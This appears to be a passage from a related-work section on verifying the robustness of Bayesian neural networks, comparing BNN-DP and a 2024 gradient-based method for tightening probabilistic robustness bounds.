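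No certified accuracy for BNNs from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available for comparison. Earlier work focused on tightening the bounds. *BNN-DP* (2023) computes them by dynamic programming, which splits the calculation into a sequence of smaller problems. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) searches for safe weights by expanding the boxes step by step, using the network's gradient. Its bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were up to 40% tighter than the best earlier ones, but they apply to the probability that a random draw is robust, not to the averaged decision that Adv-BNN makes.
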